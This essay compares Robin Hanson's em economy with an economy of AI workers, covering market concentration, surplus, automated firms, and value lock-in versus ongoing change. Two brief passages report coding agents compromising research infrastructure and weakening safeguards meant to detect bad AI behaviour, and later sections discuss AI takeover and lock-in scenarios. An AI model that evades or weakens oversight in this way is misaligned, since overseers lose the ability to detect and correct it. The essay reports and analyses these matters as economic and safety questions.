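AI work appears to be more concentrated than Hanson expected em work to be. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received nearly 90% of what businesses spent on access to language models. Hanson's figure was about 1,000 clans, and he expected different clans to lead in different trades. But a general model can work in most trades, so one family of models can compete almost everywhere.

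Individual models are replaced quickly. In 2025, models from xAI, Google and OpenAI each held first place for a time on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT about two years later. Hanson expected an em's career to last about one doubling of the economy, but GPT-4's two years were less than a seventh of the time the world economy takes to double.

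Hanson's ems retire because their minds become inflexible. A trained model doesn't change with use, but is retired because newer models overtake it. AI agents do experience something more like fatigue, as they tend to make more mistakes when the record of a long task builds up. The remedy is to start a fresh copy, as Hanson suggested for tired ems.

A company can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the files of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A saved model is like the stored copy of a young em, but it is less useful economically, because customers would usually prefer a newer model to an old one with further training. Some users do become attached to older models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users complained so much that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers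 within days.

An episode at OpenAI shows how quickly hardware can move from one model to another. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its new Astra models for security reasons. The following week, the computing used for certain training experiments on Astra fell by 59%, but researchers increased computing for other models enough to offset about 85% of the drop. These were experiments rather than paid jobs, but they support the idea that one kind of worker can replace another on existing chips within days, without the economy having to grow first.

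### Workers with no human past

Human psychology carries over least to AI workers. They learn from human writing and can imitate many human habits, but nobody can predict their behavior from a particular person's character. An employer of ems could choose somebody with a thirty-year record of honest work, while the developer of a new AI model has only tests, and the model may behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover.

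In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of its training for two weeks while it tightened controls. EconoTimes describes a later OpenAI report on two coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to detect bad behaviour by AI. Human employees sabotage their employers too, but employers know a lot about why people do it.

Many of Hanson's social forecasts therefore have no clear equivalent for AI workers. AI workers don't need sleep or holidays, so employers don't have to pay for hardware during time off. They don't marry, and they have no reason to accept or refuse being copied unless their training gives them one.

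Today's AI workers also own nothing and have no retirement to plan for, so they lack the interest in protecting retirees that Hanson hoped would also protect humans. The safety of human property would depend on whether the AI workers' owners could control them and respected everyone else's rights.

### Who gets the surplus

Hanson usually treats an em as a person who sells its labour, even if most of the pay goes to hardware. An AI worker is owned, so whatever its work is worth beyond the running cost goes to the developer that sells it or the customer that uses it.

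How the benefit is split between developers and customers depends on competition between developers. If several good models are available, customers can keep most of it. In a hypothetical survey reported by EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to keep the best coding agents. This suggests that users can gain a lot from agents, although people at the company that makes them may be unusually enthusiastic.

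A developer can also use its own model at cost while everyone else pays the list price. The larger the gap between cost and list price, the more the developer has to gain from doing its customers' work itself. A company with a much better model might do best by keeping it private and going into business as, say, a drug developer or a law firm.

Competition could remove most of the profit from each hour of AI work, but not all of it for long, because then nobody would pay to train the next model. The cost of training is the term T in Hanson's wage formula, and for a leading AI model it is very large. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 an hour to run, and customers will buy a billion hours of work before a better model replaces it. Its developer would then have to charge an average of $2 an hour to break even.

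| Equal suppliers, each with its own model | Hours sold by each | Price needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | $2 |
| 2 | 500 million | $3 |
| 5 | 200 million | $6 |
| 20 | 50 million | $21 |

With 20 suppliers, any one that attracted more customers could cut its price and still cover its costs, so the others would soon lose money. This favours a few large suppliers even if all the models are equally good. But training an em would be cheap enough for even a small clan to recover the cost, so concentration among ems depends more on differences in ability.

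Imitation has the opposite effect, because a follower can spend much less by training its model on a leader's output or starting from a freely released model. AI models are easier to imitate than clans, whose advantage lies in one particular brain, so AI developers may have to earn back their training costs in the months before others catch up. This gives them another reason to release new models often.

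Ownership also changes what happens to the income. Ems would spend their wages mostly on hardware to keep themselves running, and any clan with a little to spare could save or buy leisure. An AI worker spends nothing for itself, and its owner decides whether the income goes to luxuries, dividends or more chips. If a few companies own most of the AI workers, a government could tax those companies more easily than it could tax a trillion ems. But the companies would also have more money to spend on politics than any single clan of poor ems.

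### Firms and markets run by AI

A company might eventually own all of its workers, including its managers. Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* considers what this would change. Patel argues that people focus too much on how clever a single AI will be and too little on what many copies can do together. A firm that can copy its best engineer no longer has to search for rare talent and can instead ask which abilities would be most valuable.

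Patel expects some of the largest gains in top management. A human chief executive sees only a tiny part of what a big company does. Copies of an AI chief executive could take part in every important decision and report back to a central version, which would combine what they had learned. Since one good decision can be worth billions to a large company, it might devote enormous amounts of computing to that central version. Companies could also copy successful teams whole, including the habits that make them work, whereas today they find it hard to reproduce a good office in another city.

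Patel's AI firms could merge what their copies learn, which Hanson's firms can't do even though they can copy whole teams. Patel's firms could also grow much larger than today's companies, because managers and workers who are copies of one mind should have fewer conflicting interests. Patel doesn't think one firm would necessarily take over the whole economy, since a company that stops responding to customers and competitors can pursue the wrong goals, however efficiently it plans.

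So far, automation has gone furthest at the opposite end of the organisation from the chief executive. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its researchers' agents produced, while writing code was the largest category in January and kept growing. That may be because planning takes fewer words than coding, or because people prefer to keep the interesting decisions for themselves. Either way, the figures don't yet support the idea that the chief executive's job is the best one to automate.

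AI agents will also deal with agents that belong to other people. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) surveys what economists don't yet know about such markets, including how agents will treat one another, how they will change how firms are organized, and what institutions they will need. Hanson could often skip these questions because ems would have human habits of bargaining and could sign contracts in their own names. When an AI agent breaks a promise, somebody has to decide which human or company is responsible.

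In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask how separate such markets should be from the human economy. They expect a large agent economy to appear without anyone having designed it, and to be closely connected to ours, so a crash among the agents could spread to the human economy. They would rather design the markets in advance. They propose, among other things, using auctions to divide scarce resources fairly among the people the agents represent.

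Fairness of that kind would help only people who have agents working for them. In Hanson's scenario, the people most at risk are those who own no capital when the ems arrive. With AI workers, a person might use a very good agent without owning any part of the company that made it or the chips it runs on. If everyone else had an equally good agent, it would be useful, as a telephone is, but would not provide much income.

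## Whether such an economy keeps changing or settles

In an economy of copies, whether ems or AI systems, workers would start and stop by the minute and firms would constantly try to win each other's customers. All this activity could still lead to a single outcome. Hanson expects that nobody will be able to end the competition, but that doesn't imply that nobody will be able to determine the long-run future.

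### Four kinds of change

Four things could change in such an economy. The individuals change as some copies end and others start. Techniques change when somebody finds a better way to make things, train workers or run a firm. Power changes hands when one clan, firm or state gains control of another's wealth. Aims change when those in power come to want something different.

Each of these changes can happen without the others. Better solar panels and changes of government, for example, rarely cause each other. Likewise, the very fast turnover of copies is almost no evidence about whether aims would change.

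Aims probably matter most over the very long run. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that it matters much more whether values last than whether a particular person or regime does. These include values that specify how they should develop.

### What counts as lock-in

The best definition of lock-in that MacAskill knows comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial chance.

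Under this definition, the feature can keep changing. MacAskill points out that a society could be locked into a narrow range of changing paths, such as cycles of boom and bust. The lasting effect also may not be visible at first. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligent AI, its system of government might change dramatically over time, but which country had won could still affect how well the future went.

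The definition also excludes some outcomes that most people would call settled. If competition would have produced the same kind of world whatever anyone did, there was no uncertainty to reduce and so no moment of lock-in. In a competitive economy, lock-in would more likely happen when nobody could stop the competition any longer.

### Why competition might keep the future open

Hanson's views suggest an argument that an em economy's future would stay open, although he has not set it out in these steps:

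1. Minds that can be copied will compete for hardware and work.
2. Competition replaces anyone who stops adapting.
3. Nobody can opt out of the competition or stop it.
4. So no arrangement is permanent.

His most direct support for the conclusion is a 2022 reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill had warned that some group might use advanced AI or uploads to take over the world and keep its values in force indefinitely, since software can copy itself exactly and need not die.

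In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that immortality is not enough to secure power. He found it easy to imagine a world of competing immortals, noting that biologists thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria certainly compete.

A long life doesn't keep values fixed either. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values often change greatly, and people's values change as they age. Software doesn't die either, but Hanson says it also changes and always rots in the end. He doubts that an AI could protect its values by keeping them separate from the rest of its mind, the same doubt he raised about Shulman's superorganisms.

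Hanson thought a permanent takeover might happen in only one of the scenarios in MacAskill's book, where a single AI quickly outgrows everybody else, and he is sceptical that this will happen. He added that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That competition may prevent permanent rule, but a billion years of unwanted rule would still be bad.

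These examples show that things that last a long time usually change. But a firm can't bring back its founders exactly as they were on the day it opened, and a nation can't bring back its first parliament, whereas an em or AI regime could do something very similar.

### How the sources of change could run out

MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux so far, but denies that we can infer much about the future from this. He compares civilisation to a roulette ball, which moves wildly while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that flux can end, so the case for expecting civilisation to settle depends on whether the causes of past change are likely to disappear.

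Death is one of those causes, because rulers can't choose exactly what their successors will want or build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill describes how a dominant power might get around this. It could train an AI to enforce a particular constitution, then give that AI control of the police and army. The power would store copies of the original AI in several places in case one was destroyed. As the working versions learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares reloading the original to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means.

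This answers Hanson's examples of people and firms well, since they have no saved original. It is a less complete answer for software, which Hanson thinks rots as its context changes. The stored AI would still have its original aims after a thousand years, but it might apply them badly to a world it no longer understood. So rot threatens fixed aims mainly when the world keeps changing.

MacAskill expects the world to change less as well. Inventions have often threatened those in power, but a society that had already made nearly every possible discovery would face few such surprises. Better forecasting would help leaders avoid mistakes, and better technology would protect them from floods, droughts and disease.

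A regime would not need all these advantages from the start. Suppose a world government can probably hold power for 10 years. It might use that time to make itself secure for another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period. If the chance stays at 10%, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, although the ten together would last more than 10,000 years. If the chance halves each period, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. One reason to expect the risk to fall, according to MacAskill, is that rulers can spend each period preparing for the next, but their opponents can prepare too.

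Overall, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by only about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover, leaving most of the uncertainty in place in 2100. Variance measures the spread of possible outcomes in squared units, so a fall of a third reduces the standard deviation by only about 18%. The estimate is also an average over the ways the century might go. It is consistent with a partial narrowing that is certain to happen, or with a one-in-three chance that everything gets settled and a two-in-three chance that nothing does.

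### Rivals as the last source of change

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar list of causes in *Weak point in “most important century”*, an essay written partly in response to criticism on Hanson's blog. He argues that technology could remove most of them, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters, and governments' inability to watch everything. The exception is competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad, and better technology doesn't obviously prevent that.

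Karnofsky sees three ways that military competition might end. Whoever first automated scientific research might get several centuries ahead of everyone else within months. The major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill also discusses the last possibility, which he says would make the first division of territory extremely important, because whoever claimed a star system could keep it.

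An open society also gets more chances to lock things in as time passes, and if it does so for even a few years, it might never reopen. Karnofsky adds that digital people could live through a great deal of time by the end of this century, so a small chance of closing in each em generation would add up quickly, like the risk of war that Caplan described.

This argument is strong if the risk stays constant, but the risk may fall. People who had seen one society close might take more care to keep another from closing. The argument also depends on closed societies staying closed, and rivals could force them open again if competition continued.

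### When competition itself does the settling

In the scenarios described so far, the economy settles only if someone wins or the rivals make peace. Hanson's reply to MacAskill distinguishes this from a second route to stable values, in which no one takes over but competition in a stable environment makes the fittest values the most common.

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest account of the second route. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The standard example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, die or take up farming, and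 no one could have organised the whole world to refuse to farm.

Farming societies gave way to industrial ones because technology advanced. Assadi argues that if technology eventually stops advancing, no later revolution will change which practices win, and one set could remain dominant indefinitely. Everyone might dislike those practices and still be unable to give them up. For example, an em clan that took more time off would lose work to clans that didn't.

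Assadi adds that we may underestimate this possibility because technology currently changes too fast for selection to take full effect. A practice that is slightly better in one period may be useless in the next, so people can keep habits that are not very competitive. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer.

The clan arithmetic from earlier shows how much the pace of change matters. Suppose a clan starts with 1% of the work in a trade and gains 3% on its rivals in each round of competition. If the trade changes after 100 rounds, the clan has only about 16% of the work by then, and another clan may take the lead. If the trade never changes, the clan has 99% of the work after about 310 rounds.

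Competition can also change what people want. Minds that enjoy their work more, or fear failure more, might get more work. In a version of this idea that dates to a 1998 paper by Hanson, civilisations spreading through space gradually fill up with agents whose main goal is to reproduce and claim more territory. Assadi suggests that such agents could lose any goals that didn't help them spread, just as whales lost their feet when they no longer needed them. If somebody later stopped the competition and chose a future, the choice would reflect aims that competition had already altered.

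In Assadi's account, three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted, states could agree to ban them, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each society could ignore the others. If each had a 60% chance of appearing, given that the ones before it had not, there would still be a 6.4% chance that none appeared. Assadi gives no numbers, and argues only that dismissing an evolutionary future requires being very confident about at least one of the three.

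Hanson grants that competition may make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that they will do so "a lot faster" if central authorities regulate competition. He was objecting to MacAskill's suggestion of a "long reflection", in which humanity would spend perhaps many centuries safe from disaster, debating what a good future would be. A power that could hold back competition for that long could also impose its own values. MacAskill recognised part of this difficulty in his book, where he wrote that we may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. By 2025 he also treated concentrated global power as one of the main routes to lasting harm.

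Hanson is probably right about speed, since a strong government could impose a rule in a day, while selection might need hundreds of rounds. But the government's rule may also be easier to reverse, because the government can repeal it, at least until it has made itself unable to. In Assadi's equilibrium, no one could change the outcome by changing their mind.

### Three imagined economies

Whether an em economy would keep changing depends partly on the kind of change. The table shows which kinds would continue in three simplified cases.

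| | Individuals | Techniques | Holders of power | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same clans, with new copies every day | keep changing | change only if clans keep what copies learn | stay the same | stay the same |
| Constant rivalry with no new techniques | keep changing | stay the same | change until few rivals remain | narrow, then stay the same |
| Endless rise and collapse | keep changing | mostly disappear and return | keep changing | may keep changing |

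In the first economy, a few clans own nearly everything and restart their workers from the same saved states each morning. If a kilo-em's working day lasts eight hours, a single job could go through about two million copies in two calendar years. Each copy has the same opinions as the one it replaces. In our world, so much turnover would bring enormous change, because each new generation disagrees with the last about something. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances when older scientists die and others with better ideas replace them.

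In MacAskill's example, Stalin uploads himself in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, that regime might last indefinitely, however often it replaced its officials. A society could become similarly fixed without a dictator if parents and employers all designed new minds to share the moral views of the time.

New techniques could still appear in this economy if the clans recorded what their copies learned. These techniques might eventually disrupt the rest of the arrangement by making one clan's workers obsolete. A clan that wanted to keep its position would therefore have a reason to discourage some kinds of research, but it could do so safely only if its rivals did too.

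The second economy still has rivalry but no inventions. Power won't necessarily keep changing hands just because somebody is always trying to take it. If one clan is slightly better than the rest, it gradually takes over, as in the example of the 3% advantage. Luck has a similar effect even if all the clans are equally good.

Suppose 1,000 equally good clans each hold one of 1,000 equal contracts. Every year, each contract is reassigned at random, and a clan's chance of winning it equals that clan's current share of the contracts. A clan that loses its last contract goes out of business for good. About 370 clans disappear in the first year through bad luck alone. On average, it takes about 2,000 years for a single clan to hold every contract, and by then any aims that only the other clans had are gone. If those are years as a kilo-em experiences them, the process takes about two calendar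 years.

A small supply of newcomers changes this completely. Suppose that m contracts a year go to brand-new clans. In the long run, the chance that two contracts picked at random belong to the same clan is approximately

c = 1 / (1 + 2m)

With no newcomers, c is 1, which means that one clan has everything. With just one newcomer a year, c is a third, and with five it is about 9%. When newcomers keep arriving, no clan can keep the lead forever, even though the rules of competition are the same.

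Real clans would not behave so simply. A clan that lost all its work could keep a saved copy and return later, and customers might keep a second supplier. Hanson expects no clan to contain more than about a third of all ems. But saved copies and second suppliers would restore or protect variety, which competition does not do by itself.

### Civilisations that rise and fall

The third economy never settles, because it keeps collapsing and recovering. Hanson has written a lot about this possibility since 2023, though mostly about our own civilisation. He thinks the world suffers from *cultural drift*, meaning changes in norms and values that neither follow an earlier evolved programme nor result from selection among cultures.

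He often explains the idea by comparing cultures to firms. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* (2024), he says that company cultures tend to get worse even though managers have plenty of money and power to prevent it. Industries still improve, mostly because good firms replace bad ones. A similar process kept human cultures working a few centuries ago, when there were hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures. Most lived close to subsistence, and those that made many mistakes lost out through disease or invasion. Today there are only a few big, rich cultures, which rarely fail, so not much corrects their mistakes.

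Overcoming Bias' *What If Culture Is Unstable?* (2023) turns this into a short model. Competition with neighbours keeps the cultures of small, poor societies working. Occasionally, one of these societies drifts into a culture that makes it large and rich. It then faces weaker selection, and its shared culture shifts with internal fashions. Most of the cultures it could drift into are bad, so the society slowly collapses, and the process can start again.

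*Civs Rot*, on Overcoming Bias, describes the historical pattern Hanson has in mind. A civilisation begins poor, divided and stable. It becomes rich, unified and rising, then declines while still rich and unified, and finally returns to something like its first condition. Since growth weakens while wealth and size are still high, Hanson infers that something else, which he calls culture, went wrong first.

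That inference is rather weak. Hanson doesn't measure culture separately here, so the word covers whatever made a civilisation rise. He also starts from unusually impressive periods, and admits that some decline should follow them simply because exceptional luck rarely lasts. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, finds that agrarian civilisations disappeared at a roughly constant rate whatever their age. This counts against rot in civilisations, just as the similar finding for companies counts against it in firms. But individual civilisations may decay while the sturdier ones survive longest, which would hide the effect.

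Hanson expects our civilisation to fall too. In another Overcoming Bias post, he predicts that civilisations with quite different norms and values will replace it. In October 2026, he wrote that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless we find ways to drive adaptation other than "mass death and fragmentation".

Under those conditions, individuals and holders of power would certainly change, and aims might. But this does not make the future open in every sense. A commenter on *Civs Rot* mentions the standard model of predators and prey, in which numbers rise and crash repeatedly although nothing outside the system changes:

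dx/dt = x · (a − b · y)

dy/dt = y · (c · x − d)

Here x is the number of prey, y the number of predators, and a, b, c and d are constants. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply until they have eaten too many prey, then starve until the prey recover. The cycle repeats exactly, and the size of its swings depends on the starting numbers. This is a simple example of being locked into a moving pattern, because anyone who knew the equations could predict every later crash, even though the world would hardly seem settled to someone living through one.

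Human cycles would be much less regular, especially if each new civilisation had different values. They also probably could not continue forever. If knowledge survived each collapse, later civilisations would start from a higher level, and one of them might develop the technology to stop the cycle or lock in its own values. The cycle could therefore be endless only if each collapse destroyed much of what people knew. That seems less likely for ems, who could store copies of trained experts, than for ancient empires.

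### Drift among ems and AI workers

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (Overcoming Bias, 2024), Hanson asks how an em civilisation would differ from ours in selection, variety and drift, rather than simply assuming that it would rise and fall as ours does.

Hanson expects cultural selection to be much stronger, because at subsistence wages a group with a bad culture could again succumb to poverty, war or disease. The effect on cultural variety is unclear. Cheap communication and big cities would push ems towards one shared culture, but different groups might handle the transition from humans to ems in different ways. Hanson sees no reason for the natural rate of drift to differ much from ours after adjusting for how much faster everything would happen. However, humans who feared ems or AI might control them so strictly that they couldn't form their own cultures, and human cultural drift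 would then continue for both groups.

He is a bit more hopeful in a more recent Overcoming Bias post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*. People dislike markets running more of human life but seem to mind less if markets run the world of AI. Competition there might be strong enough to end cultural drift. He thinks this could fail if people loved AI enough to protect it from the market or feared it enough to force it to follow human culture. A reader asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more "adaptive", since the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether.

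Hanson's other hope is that people will learn to manage culture deliberately, with better forms of government and values that give more weight to adaptation. He describes this in an Overcoming Bias post on the end of culture as we know it, and admits that changing people's values would be the hardest part.

These proposals are hard to reconcile with the argument for openness, because drift is one of the few processes that would keep producing new aims without anybody planning it. Hanson sees drift as a defect and expects competition among poor ems to correct it. If he is right, an em economy would have less random change in its values than ours does. Its cultures would stay closer to whatever works, so they would keep changing only if what works kept changing.

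### The missing premise

The second premise of the openness argument is that competition replaces anyone who stops adapting. But in an unchanging world, a clan that already does everything as well as possible has nothing to adapt to, and changing would put it at a disadvantage. The conclusion that no arrangement is permanent therefore needs a further premise, that something keeps changing what it takes to win, and does so often enough that selection doesn't finish before the next change.

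New techniques are the most obvious source of change, and Hanson expects one of them, AI that outdoes ems, to end the em era. But fast growth would bring physical limits closer. If total output doubled every month, it would take only about 36 years to grow by the factor of 10^129 that Barnett gave as an example of impossible growth. Growth must therefore slow long before then. Invention could continue for some time after growth had ended, but there would be fewer resources to spare for research and perhaps fewer things left to discover.

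Outside shocks could also keep such an economy changing. Earthquakes, solar storms and shortages would sometimes ruin one clan and spare another, though MacAskill and Karnofsky both expect advanced technology to make such events much less disruptive. Contact with another civilisation would be a bigger shock, but Hanson guesses that we would wait around a billion years for it.

Copying errors drive much of biological evolution, and they could introduce new aims among ems too. Karnofsky points out that digital systems can keep several copies of anything important and use them to reverse accidental changes. Ems would have some choice about how thoroughly to do this. A clan might allow some variation in the hope of finding improvements, as Shulman expects superorganisms to do, but it would presumably keep its basic loyalties fixed.

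Rivalry might also keep an economy changing without any new inventions. If clans that specialise in attack beat traders, traders beat clans that specialise in defence, and defenders beat attackers, no strategy can win for good, and power could change hands forever. As with the predators and prey, however, the same few strategies would keep coming back, so this would lead more to turnover in power than to new aims.

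Karnofsky describes a more fully open future, which he calls "true dynamism". It would avoid both governments that lock in whatever they like and competition that fills the galaxy with beings who do little except strive for resources. He suggests that people might have to preserve it deliberately, with measures that prevent those two outcomes and enforce some diversity or even randomness. But that would require somebody strong enough to restrain the competition, which the third premise of the openness argument rules out.
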